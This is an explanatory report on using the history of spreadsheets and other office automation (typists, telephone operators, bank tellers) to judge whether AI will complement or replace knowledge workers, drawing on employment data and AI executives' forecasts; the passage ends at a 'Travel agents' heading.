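# Using the history of spreadsheets to predict whether AI will complement or replace knowledge workers

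## What spreadsheets automated and why they are compared with AI

A spreadsheet is a grid of rows and columns in which a person enters some figures and calculates others from them. Accountants kept such grids on paper long before computers. In 1979 a program called VisiCalc began to do the arithmetic for anyone with a desktop computer, and over the following decades the number of bookkeeping clerks fell while the number of accountants and financial analysts grew. People often cite that record when they predict that AI will take over the dull parts of office work and leave people with more work of a better kind. Some of the people who build AI systems have predicted close to the opposite. Spreadsheets took over much less than the whole of accounting, so judging which prediction fits a particular occupation starts with identifying the tasks they did take over.

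### From the ledger to Excel

A spreadsheet was originally a two-page spread across the open fold of a paper ledger, as the economist Tim Harford explains in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. Results from several of these sheets went into larger master sheets. Correcting one invoice changed the totals of its column and row, which changed other totals, including those on the master sheet. Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s, told the radio reporter Jacob Goldstein in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* that he had to erase the old figures and re-add every column and row, which could take a day for one small change.

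In the spring of 1978 Dan Bricklin, a former programmer studying at Harvard Business School, watched a lecturer rework figures by hand on a blackboard. He imagined a blackboard on which he could change one number and see the others update. At the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), he said the idea also came from a class project. He had written a small program to run some numbers, but ordinary programming was too slow for a question that had just come up, and a friend with a programmable calculator got the answer first.

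His friend Bob Frankston started writing the code in November 1978 and, as he recalls in *Implementing VisiCalc*, they shipped the first production copy in October 1979. Frankston told the workshop that the grid was the big breakthrough because it supplied a naming system. Each cell's address is its column letter and row number, so a formula in one cell can refer to other cells, and the program can work out which results depend on a changed figure. Hackaday's *A Brief History of the Spreadsheet* (2025) gives an electrical example of why the order of calculation matters: a program has to compute current from voltage and resistance before it can compute power from the current, and some spreadsheet programs have not handled this well.

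VisiCalc had predecessors on mainframes, but it was the one ordinary accountants could buy, for $99. According to Public Accountant's *Microsoft Excel is 40* (2025), VisiCalc cut 20 hours of manual calculation to 15 minutes. Lotus 1-2-3, built to exploit the new IBM personal computer, followed in 1983 and sold more than 100,000 copies in nine months. Microsoft released Excel in 1985, at first only for Apple's Macintosh. Its designers prioritised fast recalculation, so they made it update only the cells that a change affected, while rivals recalculated the whole sheet. In 1987 Excel had perhaps 6% of the PC spreadsheet market, against 85% for Lotus, and it took the lead only after Windows spread in the 1990s. Throughout this period, the division of labour between the program and its user changed little.

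### What the person still supplied

Three cells can show that division. Suppose a shop owner wants to know whether next month's income will cover next month's bills. She types the $40,000 she expects from customers in cell A1 and the $35,000 she has to pay in A2. In A3 she types the formula =A1-A2, and the cell shows 5,000. When she hears that a customer who owes her $10,000 may pay late, she changes A1 to 30,000, and A3 changes to −5,000. Any cells that depended on A3, such as the size of a bank loan and the interest on it, would update immediately too. On paper, she would have to erase and recalculate each figure by hand, as Sneider spent a day doing.

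The program did the subtraction, but the owner decided that a late payment was worth asking about, chose the formula, and supplied both inputs, one of which was a guess about how a customer would behave. Her formula left out any money the shop already had in the bank. She also had to interpret the result, because −5,000 is an emergency for a shop with an empty account but a nuisance for one with $50,000 in it.

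Mistakes in real spreadsheets show the same split between doing a calculation and deciding which one to do. Harford recounts how JP Morgan lost $6 billion in part because a formula in a risk model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look half its true size. The software did the division correctly, but someone had entered the wrong formula.

With spreadsheets, Sneider's clients began to play what he called the what-if game, asking what would happen if they hired more people, charged a little less, or borrowed. Answering each question used to take hours of re-adding, but now took only a few keystrokes and the time of someone who could make sense of the result.

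### The argument from spreadsheets to AI

Harford draws the inference outright. What happened in accounting and finance is, he writes, "a harbinger of what is coming to other white-collar jobs". Mark Koziel, who heads the American accountants' institute AICPA, made a related case to his members in 2025. As CFO Brew reported, he reminded them that people had forecast the end of accountants when the calculator arrived, again with the microcomputer and again with the spreadsheet, and he expected AI to cause "a temporary blip". Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

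1. Spreadsheet software did most of the arithmetic of accounting and left people the tasks that needed judgement.
2. Analysis became cheaper, so managers and clients asked for more of it, and the number of accountants and analysts grew.
3. AI will do some of the tasks in other office jobs and leave people the rest.
4. Cheaper office work will again bring enough new demand to keep those people busy.
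5. Therefore AI will raise the demand for most office workers, although it will cost some of them their jobs.

The first two steps describe the past, though the "so" in the second needs its own evidence. Steps three and four are forecasts, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on them. Koziel's list of false alarms supports these forecasts less than it seems to. Accountants using the earlier machines still chose what to calculate and interpreted the results, so the profession's survival is weak evidence about a machine that might do both. Koziel's colleague Tom Hood was more guarded, saying that the finance chiefs he works with had no immediate plans to cut staff but expected to be slowing their hiring in five years.

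Harford's own claim is weaker than the five-step argument. He says automation removes the parts of a job that are easy to automate, and the job that remains can be better or worse than before. His example of a worse job is a warehouse picker's, where a headset breaks the work into instructions so small that nothing interesting remains. The third step also has defenders in the technology industry. Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI* cites an interview in which Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that jobs are harder to automate away than AI companies keep telling people.

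### The opposing claim

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, gave the best-known version of the contrary forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Companies were then using AI mainly to help people do their jobs, but he expected them to shift to having AI do the jobs, perhaps within a couple of years. They would do this using AI agents, which carry out a sequence of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. *Behind the Curtain* acknowledges that past technologies created more jobs than they destroyed over the long run, but suggests that AI might differ in its speed and in the number of occupations it would reach at once. If that is right, step four is doubtful even where step three holds.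 A clerk who lost her job to a spreadsheet in 1985 could look for other office work that spreadsheets had barely touched, whereas a worker displaced by AI might have fewer such options.

In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks done by people who work at a computer, including lawyers and accountants.

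Both men have since qualified what they said. In May 2026, at an Anthropic press briefing on financial services, Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He invoked the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, pointed out that Amodei then weakened this reassurance by adding that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did.

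The writer Cal Newport counts Amodei among the AI leaders who have begun to pull back from talk of automation, which seems only half right. About a year after Amodei's original forecast, Bloomberg asked him whether it still stood, and he replied, "I'm still the same order of concern" (quoted in Telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions*). In June 2026, a month after the briefing, he wrote in a policy essay that large and lasting job losses may be inherent in a technology that reproduces human thinking so broadly (summarised in IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失*, 2026). The two positions are consistent if they describe different periods. AI makes workers more productive while part of the job still needs a person, and it replaces them as that part shrinks toward nothing. On that view, the history of spreadsheets is a fair guide to the first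 period but a poor guide to the second.

Suleyman's February forecast was about tasks rather than whole jobs. In June 2026 the interviewer in Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job* read it back to him and asked whether lawyers and accountants would really have no jobs a year later. Suleyman objected that he had said "tasks", and that a role can survive the automation of its parts. He also granted that over some longer period AI would automate more and more jobs and roles as well. In October he cited an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would take only about 5% of jobs in ten years, according to IT之家's *10年内仅5%* (2026).

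In his most recent forecast, dated 7 December 2026, he expects AI to exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge-work tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028 (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). This is slightly later than he predicted before, and it now refers to performance rather than full automation. A firm may still pay a person to do or check a task that AI does better. Anyone who accepts both this forecast and Acemoglu's 5% has to believe that the remaining tasks are enough to preserve nearly every job, which could be true but needs an argument.

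### Tasks, jobs, complements and substitutes

In this report, a task is one piece of work with its own result, such as checking a bank statement against the firm's own records. A job is the set of tasks that one worker does for pay, and an occupation is a group of similar jobs. Automation is partial when machines do some of the tasks needed for a result but a person must still do at least one. It is full when machines can do all of them, including checking the result and handling exceptions. Software that drafts a contract only partly automates the work if a lawyer must still read the draft before anyone signs, however good the draft is.

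A technology complements workers when it raises demand for their labour, and substitutes for them when it lowers that demand by doing their work. Economists also distinguish between automating and augmenting labour. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) separates occupations in which AI automates labour from those in which it augments labour. A technology can augment workers and still reduce demand for them. A program that makes every bookkeeper twice as fast augments bookkeepers in the everyday sense, but if their employers want no more bookkeeping than before, they need half as many bookkeepers. Whether the program is a complement therefore depends partly on how much bookkeeping employers want once they have it.

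The same technology can also substitute for some workers and complement others. The spreadsheet was a substitute for a clerk whose job was to add up columns, and a complement to an accountant whom clients paid for advice. Sneider had done both kinds of work. The software did the adding for him and made the rest of his time more valuable, but a clerk who only added up columns had no other work to fall back on.

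### A forecast to carry through the steps

The later steps use an invented example of an analyst who prepares a monthly cash forecast, an estimate of how much money a business will have in the bank over the coming months. It is a larger version of the shop owner's three cells. The forecast takes ten hours at $50 an hour, for a total of $500. The analyst spends seven hours, or $350, on arithmetic and copying figures, and three hours, or $150, on choosing the assumptions, explaining the result to the managers and answering for it if it turns out wrong.

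Software that does the seven hours of work for almost nothing partially automates the forecast and cuts its cost to $150. A business that keeps ordering one forecast a month now needs three hours of the analyst's time instead of ten, so the analyst gains only if the lower price brings in many more orders. If the business had instead paid a clerk for the seven hours and the analyst for the three, the clerk would have lost this work regardless of how many orders came in. If an AI system could also do the last three hours, extra orders would create no work for the analyst either.

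Using the spreadsheet record to predict the future of another occupation therefore requires answering several questions in order. What happened to clerks, accountants and analysts after 1979, and how much of it did the software cause? Which other technologies offer a closer comparison? Which tasks will remain, and who will be able to do them? Will cheaper work create enough new demand? Is the AI system a tool for a worker, or does it do the whole task? What happens to jobs and pay if no necessary task needs a person? Does the prediction match the data on jobs and pay since 2022?

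## Establishing what happened to bookkeepers, accountants and analysts

People who use the history of spreadsheets to predict the effects of AI usually quote one of two sets of American figures. Both show the number of bookkeeping clerks falling and the number of accountants rising, but they cover different years and different jobs. The people who quote them rarely compare accountants with the rest of the workforce, a simple calculation that makes the record look much less favorable for accountants.

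### The figures people quote

An episode of the radio programme and podcast Planet Money found that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980. Harford repeated these numbers for the BBC as a comparison between 1980 and "today". The episode first ran in 2015, according to *Episode 606* (2017), radio station WUSF's page for a repeat broadcast, so the comparison ends in about that year.

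The other set is the bank Morgan Stanley's counts for 1987 and 2000, quoted in *Worried AI will take your job?* (Turner, 2023). Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell from about 2 million to just above 1.5 million. Accountants and auditors rose from about 1.3 million to 1.5 million, and management analysts and financial managers from about 0.6 million to 1.5 million. Turner concluded that new jobs in adjacent occupations had outnumbered the lost ones.

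Neither set has a separate count of financial analysts, although people often list them among the occupations that gained. Management analysts are mostly consultants who advise organisations on management, and financial managers run finance departments, so an analyst who prepares the monthly cash forecast might not belong in either group.

The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. Morgan Stanley's count of clerks fell by about 500,000 in thirteen years, which is more than the 400,000 drop that Planet Money found for the whole period from 1980 to 2015. If both are right, the number of clerks must have risen by a net 100,000 or so in the years Morgan Stanley left out. That rise probably didn't happen in the early 2000s, because the number of full-time clerks dropped from 1.13 million in 2001 to 978,000 in 2003, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, an official series that the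 Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. If it happened before 1987, the number of clerks was still growing while accountants were buying VisiCalc and Lotus 1-2-3. But the discrepancy is at least as likely to come from rounding and from differences in which jobs each source counted.

### Growth compared with the rest of the workforce

An occupation can grow just because the whole workforce does. Total US employment rose 21.7%, from 112.4 million in 1987 to 136.9 million in 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. The number of accountants and auditors rose by only about 15% over the same period. It would have had to reach about 1.58 million in 2000 for them to keep their share of all jobs. The table gives the same calculation for each of Morgan Stanley's groups.

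| Group | 1987 | 2000 | Change | Number in 2000 if the group had grown with total employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 2.0m | 1.5m | −25% | 2.4m |
| Accountants and auditors | 1.3m | 1.5m | +15% | 1.6m |
| Management analysts and financial managers | 0.6m | 1.5m | +150% | 0.7m |
| All of these together | 3.9m | 4.5m | +15% | 4.7m |
| Total US employment | 112.4m | 136.9m | +22% | |

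Morgan Stanley's counts are round numbers, so the number of accountants could have grown by as little as 7% (from 1.35 million to 1.45 million) or as much as 24% (from 1.25 million to 1.55 million), which would be slightly faster than total employment. Accountants therefore probably fell a little behind the workforce, and at best roughly kept up with it, though they still did far better than the clerks. Slower growth than average is weak support for the idea that the spreadsheet raised demand for accountants, but it doesn't refute it, since they might have done worse without spreadsheets.

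Planet Money's figures allow a cruder version of the same check. Total employment rose by 50% between 1980 and 2015, so a gain of 600,000 accountants is faster than average only if the country had fewer than about 1.2 million of them in 1980. That is quite possible, since it had about 1.3 million in 1987. The number of accountants may therefore have grown slightly faster than the workforce over this longer period.

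Management analysts and financial managers account for 900,000 of the 1.1 million jobs that Turner set against the clerks' losses. All the occupations in the table together gained 600,000 jobs between 1987 and 2000, although their combined share of employment shrank slightly. Clerks and accountants alone lost a net 300,000. Whether to count the analysts and managers depends on how much of their growth the spreadsheet caused, which we can't tell from job counts. Harford thinks many jobs in high finance, where people spend their days varying the numbers in a scenario, barely existed before electronic spreadsheets. This is plausible for someone who models mergers but less obvious for a consultant who reorganises hospitals.

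### How the years and the categories change the lesson

According to a Bloomberg Tax analysis reported by Fortune (2022), the number of employed accountants and auditors peaked in 2019 and had fallen 17% by 2021. The UCLA Anderson Review, also drawing on Bloomberg, put the number at about 1.6 million, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier. Together, these reports imply a peak of roughly 1.94 million.

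Combining the 2019 peak with Morgan Stanley's counts shows that the number of accountants grew 29% between 2000 and 2019, while total employment grew 15%. Whether one can fairly say that the profession thrived alongside its software or fell behind depends on the end year. From 1987 to 2019, the number of accountants grew 49% and total employment grew 40%, but if the period ends in 2021, the figures are 24% and 36%. This series is rough because it combines several publications, but Morgan Stanley's rounding is too small to explain the reversal.

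The drop after 2019 is hard to interpret. Total employment fell by only 3% between 2019 and 2021, so the pandemic's general effect on jobs does not explain it. It is also hard to blame software that firms had already used for decades, and Fortune noted that companies were as eager to hire accountants as before.

Counting by industry gives another result. Compared with 2017, employment in firms that sell accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services was 3.5% higher in 2021 and 10.7% higher in 2022, according to FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*. This measure includes receptionists at payroll companies but excludes accountants who work for car makers. Writers can therefore make accounting look healthy in these years by counting by industry, or unhealthy by counting by occupation.

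The choice of years matters less for clerks, because most choices show a decline. Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* gives 1.17 million in 2024, about 41% below Morgan Stanley's count for 1987, though the underlying surveys may differ. The count also depends heavily on who is included. For 2000, the full-time series shows 1.11 million clerks and Morgan Stanley shows more than 1.5 million, presumably because Morgan Stanley also counted people who worked part time or for themselves.

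None of these counts tracks individual people. Turner himself cautioned that a bookkeeper who loses her job may be unable to retrain as an accountant, in which case the growth of accounting does little to help her. Clerks earned $48,770 on average in 2024, while accountants and auditors earned $100,054, according to Data USA's *Accountants & auditors*. The average clerk was 49 years old, which is late to start an accounting degree. For the clerks who stayed, *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) links the effects of automation to the expertise their remaining tasks required.

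In 1983 the government replaced the list of occupations in the monthly household survey it uses to estimate the size of each occupation, which also complicates comparisons that start in 1980. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2000) describes the new categories as "so radically different" from the old ones that they broke the historical series. Officials classified a fifth of the survey's records from six months in 1981 and 1982 under both systems, then used the results to estimate what the new categories would have contained between 1972 and 1982. A count of accountants in 1980 is therefore either one of these estimates or not comparable with later counts, and Harford does not mention which Planet Money used.

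Morgan Stanley avoided that break by starting in 1987, but its period includes another new list of occupations in 1992 and a redesigned questionnaire in 1994. The 1992 list caused a few breaks, particularly in the group for technical, sales and administrative support jobs, which includes bookkeeping clerks. Also, by 1987 accountants had been using electronic spreadsheets for eight years, so the data misses whatever VisiCalc and the early versions of Lotus had already done to their jobs.

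Job titles can also change when the work hasn't. Suppose a clerk does the seven hours of arithmetic for the monthly cash forecast and an analyst does the other three hours of work. The business then buys a spreadsheet program, the clerk learns to use it, and her title changes to financial analyst. The survey would show one fewer clerk and one more analyst, although the same person is still working on the same forecast. The counts would change in the same way if the business instead dismissed her and hired a finance graduate as an analyst.

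### What else could have caused the changes

On the radio, Goldstein attributed both the loss of clerks and the growth in accountants to spreadsheets. But spreadsheets arrived alongside many other changes, so their effect on these jobs is hard to isolate.

Clerical work was shrinking throughout the economy. Office and administrative support jobs grew from less than 12% of US employment in 1950 to about 17% in 1980, then fell back to their 1950s share by 2019, according to NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a summary of research by Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe. That group includes typists and filing clerks, whose work spreadsheets barely affected, so bookkeeping jobs would probably have declined somewhat even without spreadsheets. But bookkeeping's share of all jobs fell faster, by nearly 40% from 1987 to 2000, while the share of office support jobs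 took almost forty years to fall by roughly 30%. The faster decline seems to have had a more specific cause than the personal computer.

Spreadsheets may not explain what happened to bookkeeping clerks. Harford mentions that other accounting programs existed long before VisiCalc, and many of them did tasks closer to a clerk's. A 1997 survey in the Journal of Accountancy found accountants using computers to post transactions, prepare tax returns, and track receivables (money customers owe) and fixed assets, as well as to explore what-if questions on spreadsheets. Posting, which means copying each transaction into the right account, was a large part of what bookkeeping clerks did. A spreadsheet speeds up recalculation, but somebody still has to enter the transactions. An accounting package can record a sale, update the customer's balance and produce the monthly accounts from a single entry.

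QuickBooks, the best-known package for small firms, went on sale in 1992, in the middle of Morgan Stanley's period. Its maker, Intuit, aimed it at business owners with little or no accounting knowledge. By 2005 it had three million customers and 74% of the retail market, according to *Business Software Adoption Through the Lens of Directed Technological Change* (Kim, Sutherland and Vetter, 2025). One owner, who said it saved her ten hours a week, had wanted "something I could just let do the work for me". In the early 2000s many private firms still prepared their accounts on paper or on spreadsheets. Kim and colleagues class both as manual methods, so in their account the software replaced spreadsheets as well as paper.

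If accounting packages did more than spreadsheets to reduce the number of clerks, the usual lesson drawn from spreadsheets needs some revision. The clerks' job losses would then be evidence of what happens when software takes over a routine process from data entry to report, and would have little to do with what-if analysis in spreadsheets.

The growth of accountants also has rival explanations. Liu et al. (2025) combined measures of technological change covering almost two centuries with census data on occupations. They found that twentieth-century technology consistently raised demand for occupations that required more education and paid more. Given that trend, one would expect accountants to gain on clerks even without spreadsheets. The trend may not continue, because their model predicts that AI will reverse it in the medium run and favour less educated and lower-paid occupations.

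Regulation also created work for accountants. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It required the managers and auditors of public companies to report on internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. The larger companies had to comply from late 2004. Haskell & White, an accounting firm in California, offered its staff $20,000 for referring an experienced accountant if the firm hired them, and complained that audits could now take up to 60% longer. The Act cannot explain anything before 2002, but it could well explain part of the growth between 2000 and 2019, and the work it created did not come from cheaper analysis.

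### When a shortage of accountants brings in the software

Causation can also run the other way. If accountants are scarce and expensive, firms have a reason to buy software that does some of the accountants' work. Software use and the number of accountants would then rise together because demand for accounting had driven up both.

Kim and colleagues tested this using data on American private firms from 1999 to 2008. They searched online résumés covering 57 million jobs at 2.4 million firms for phrases such as "install QuickBooks". They took the earliest year in which a firm's employees mentioned accounting software as the year the firm adopted it. In states where accountants' hourly pay, which averaged about $25, rose by a dollar, the number of firms adopting accounting software the following year was 1.5% to 1.8% higher (the paper gives both figures).

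A booming local economy might cause both higher pay and more software adoption, so the researchers used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a cleaner test. The Act applied to public companies but not private firms, though both hired from the same pool of accountants. If two states each had 1,000 accountants, but one had a single public company and the other had five, the Act should cause a worse shortage in the state with five. As expected, pay rose by $1.11 an hour more in the third of states with the fewest accountants per public company than in the third with the most. Before the Act, adoption of accounting software did not differ detectably between these states. In 2004 it jumped in the states with a shortage. Adoption of antivirus software, which has nothing to do with accountants, showed no such pattern, so general enthusiasm for computers is unlikely to explain the jump.

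This is good evidence that scarcity leads firms to adopt accounting software, though it concerns QuickBooks and its rivals in the 2000s, not Lotus 1-2-3 in the 1980s. It also shows that if accountants are most in demand where firms buy the most software, we can't infer that the software created the demand, because the demand may have come first.

Kim and colleagues also looked at what happened after firms adopted the software. The number of accountants per private firm fell more in the shortage states, and the accountants who remained listed more operations and strategy tasks, such as purchasing and planning, on their résumés. The researchers interpret the fall as displacement by software. But they also found that accountants left private firms and small audit firms for public companies and the largest audit firms, in greater numbers in the shortage states, which suggests that these moves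 contributed to the fall. Some private firms may have lost their accountants before buying the software. The change in tasks better fits the optimistic account of spreadsheets, in which accountants who no longer had to compile the figures did more planning with them.

### Accounting graduates after 2009

Later data put accountants well behind their nearest competitors, although histories of the spreadsheet usually count them among the winners. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter (2024), in *Technological Investment and Accounting*, studied 662,815 Americans with undergraduate business degrees, using census surveys from 2009 to 2019. They matched each person's industry with its yearly spending on software, then compared accounting majors with finance and other business majors, allowing for each major's usual employment and pay in each industry.

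Spending on off-the-shelf software typically grew by 11% a year. Growth of that size was associated with a 0.8% rise in the number of accounting graduates an industry employed, compared with 2.4% for finance graduates and 1.7% for other business graduates. Employment of accounting graduates therefore rose with software spending, but by less than employment of the other graduates. Some of the rise may have occurred because expanding industries buy more software and also hire more graduates of all kinds, so the comparison between majors is more informative than any of the figures alone.

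Employers and professional bodies have tended to blame a shortage of recruits. Ben Lansford, who runs a master's programme in accounting at Rice University, told Fortune in 2022 that there was "definitely an accountant shortage". Friedman and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at pay. If too few people want to be accountants, firms should have to pay them more, as they did after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whereas pay should weaken if firms want fewer accountants. They found that as an industry's software spending rose, finance graduates' pay rose, while accounting graduates' pay stayed flat or fell slightly.

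The result held when they compared people in the same state and year, who faced the same licensing rules for accountants. It also held when they compared accounting and finance graduates within the same industry and year, and when they allowed for spending on equipment, which would rise in any boom. They do not rule out a shortage of recruits as well, and they call the relationship an association. They also grouped people by major, not occupation, so an accounting graduate who became a finance director still counts in the accounting group. But weak demand explains the lagging pay better than a shortage does, and employers can sincerely report a shortage while offering wages that send graduates elsewhere.

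The outcome varied with age and training. Among the oldest quarter of accounting graduates, pay fell as software spending grew. Those who had also minored in a technical field such as computing, mathematics or engineering gained about 1.5% in a typical year of software growth, but they were only about 2% of accounting graduates.

Students seem to have responded to the widening pay gap between accounting and finance. In 1990, accounting majors made up 22% of American business graduates and finance majors 10%. By 2021, accounting had fallen to 14% and finance had risen to 16%, the first time in the data that finance was ahead. The typical accounting graduate earned about $5,000 a year less than the typical finance graduate in 2009 and $17,000 less in 2021. In states where the gap widened, fewer students chose accounting in the following years and more chose finance. Pay can't be the whole explanation,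 because accounting had already lost much of its share in the late 1990s.

Finance graduates use spreadsheets at least as heavily as accountants do, so the difference between them probably lies in the tasks each group still does after software automated others. The two studies also suggest a feedback loop in which software holds down accountants' pay, fewer students train as accountants, and firms respond to the resulting shortage by buying more software. Neither study tested the whole loop.

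## Choosing comparison cases beyond the spreadsheet

People often use accountants to predict how AI will affect office jobs, partly because there are still so many accountants. Word processors came into offices in the same years as spreadsheets, and the typists who used them have almost disappeared, but people reassuring office workers rarely mention typists. Anyone who looks only at surviving occupations will conclude that technology seldom eliminates occupations, even if it often does.

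The choice of end date can have the same effect. An August 2026 article in Fortune used bank tellers to temper fears about AI, noting that their numbers held roughly steady from 1980 to 2010 despite the cash machine. That is correct, but the numbers began to fall around 2010. A Brookings article likewise observed that the United States had slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007, although the number had peaked in between.

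A fairer method is to choose cases by what the technology did to the work, and only then look up what happened to the jobs. The economists David Deming and Lawrence Summers measured how much the whole mix of American occupations changed between 1880 and 2024 (Harvard Gazette, 2025), which avoids choosing cases but doesn't explain why one occupation shrank and another didn't. Explaining that requires individual cases, and four other office occupations have fairly good records.

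### Typists and secretaries

Word processors let typists correct a mistake and reprint the page, instead of retyping it as they often had to on a typewriter. In 1983, Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein of the Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote in *Occupational employment projections through 1995* that typists were "apt to decline due to word processors". They were right. The official *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* counted 257,020 word processors and typists. About 36,000 remain, a fall of 86%, according to workxyz's *Word Processors and Typists*, a page that republishes the bureau's data. The technology had probably already reduced the number of typists before 2000.

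People still do the typing, but hardly anyone is paid to do only that. Edinformatics' *Data Entry and Information Processing Workers*, a career guide, attributes the decline to personal computers, which let other workers do their own typing. A manager who used to dictate a letter now types it herself, and typing has become part of nearly every other office job.

Secretaries lasted longer, presumably because typing was only one of their tasks. Even so, 1.6 million secretarial and administrative-assistant jobs have disappeared since 2000, almost 40% of the total, as technology took over filing and answering telephones (Feintzeig, *More than 1.6 million secretarial and administrative-assistant jobs have vanished since 2000*). Manthorpe's *The case of the disappearing secretary* counts almost two million secretaries still working outside law and medicine. Medical secretaries are an exception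 to the decline, and the bureau expects their number to grow 4% by 2034 because healthcare is growing (Fortune, July 2026).

### Telephone operators

Until the 1920s, an operator connected almost every local call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let customers dial calls themselves. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to connect the call. Feigenbaum and Gross studied the effects of this change in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), using data on more than 2,800 American cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which changed to dial by 1940.

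AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network, typically spent two or three years preparing to automate an exchange and then switched it over in a few minutes. The number of young women working as operators in the city then fell by 50% to 80%. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. These tasks were harder, so the remaining jobs went to more experienced women, who tended to be older.

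Growing demand led AT&T to automate and did not save the other jobs. Each new subscriber could call every existing one, so the cost of connecting calls by hand rose faster than the number of customers. Once machines connected local calls, additional local calls created no work for operators. Telephone companies usually raised their rates when they switched to machines, rather than lowering them.

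To find out what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross had to trace women who had changed their names when they married. Using family trees that genealogists had posted online, they linked about 27,000 operators to their census records from ten years later. They compared operators in cities that had changed to dial with operators in cities that hadn't, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

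Operators whose city had changed were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among women who still worked, the change made a move to a lower-paying occupation about 10 points more likely. Many women of that period left paid work within ten years anyway, which probably made the effects smaller. A government survey of 78 displaced operators found that a year later, the telephone company had re-employed 18 and another 33 had found work in other industries, many of them after a period of unemployment and at lower pay.

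Young women who reached working age after the changeover did much better, and were as likely to have a job as before. Operators' share of young women's jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, while restaurant work gained 0.8 points and typing and secretarial work gained 0.5. Most of the added secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in wages, though their data could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction. But employment fell after the changeover in cities where the Great Depression was most severe. So later entrants escaped the damage only where other employers were hiring. Some became typists, an occupation that word processors nearly eliminated half a century later.

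The change was sudden in each city but slow across the country. Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the 1880s, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021). AT&T began installing it in the late 1910s, had 60% of its telephones on dial by 1940, and finished in 1978.

### Bank tellers, before and after the smartphone

Cash machines took over the tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more, and the number of urban branches rose 43%. The remaining tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, and selling them other services.

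Bessen's figures don't support the claim, sometimes made, that cash machines created teller jobs. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, while 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859, or 7% fewer. The number of branches would have had to rise 54% to keep teller employment level. Econlife (2015) gives national counts of 500,000 tellers in 1985 and 527,000 in 2002, a 5% rise, while the number of cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000. Total employment grew 22% between 1987 and 2000 alone. In remarks quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Bessen also said banks wanted more branches partly because of deregulation.

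Then customers began to bank on their computers and phones. The number of branches peaked in 2010, according to LSU's *The Case of the Disappearing Bank Branches* (2025), and fell 19% between 2014 and 2024, according to Adams and Sherlund's *Where's The Bank?* (2025). *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) gives some evidence that the decline is linked to digital banking. Branches are profitable partly because customers leave money in accounts that pay little interest. Branches opened and closed more often where financially sophisticated households had taken up digital banking and moved their money sooner for a better rate. The pandemic sped up closures by making people rely more on digital services.

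Estimates of the number of bank tellers in 2010 differ. The University of Michigan gives about 600,000, while the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* describes a fall of nearly 30%, to just over 340,000, which implies about 485,000 in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives 339,200 for 2025, so the number has fallen by between 30% and 43% since 2010. The bureau expects a further 13% fall by 2035.

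The investment firm Marcellus quotes a writer who explains the contrast by saying that the cash machine did the teller's tasks, while the iPhone made the job irrelevant. He cites Bank of America, whose headcount fell from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018. Those figures cover far more than tellers, so they are weak evidence. The distinction is still useful, because customers who got cash from a machine still went into the branch for other things, while customers with a banking app often had no reason to go.

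The number of US bank branches may have stopped falling. EMARKETER's *US branch cuts bottom out as the focus turns to high-value relationships* reports a net gain of 535 in 2025. But the new branches may not bring back many tellers, because banks now build them more for advice than for transactions. Tellers refer customers who want loans to colleagues, so some of the work that still needs a person belongs to another occupation.

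### Travel agents

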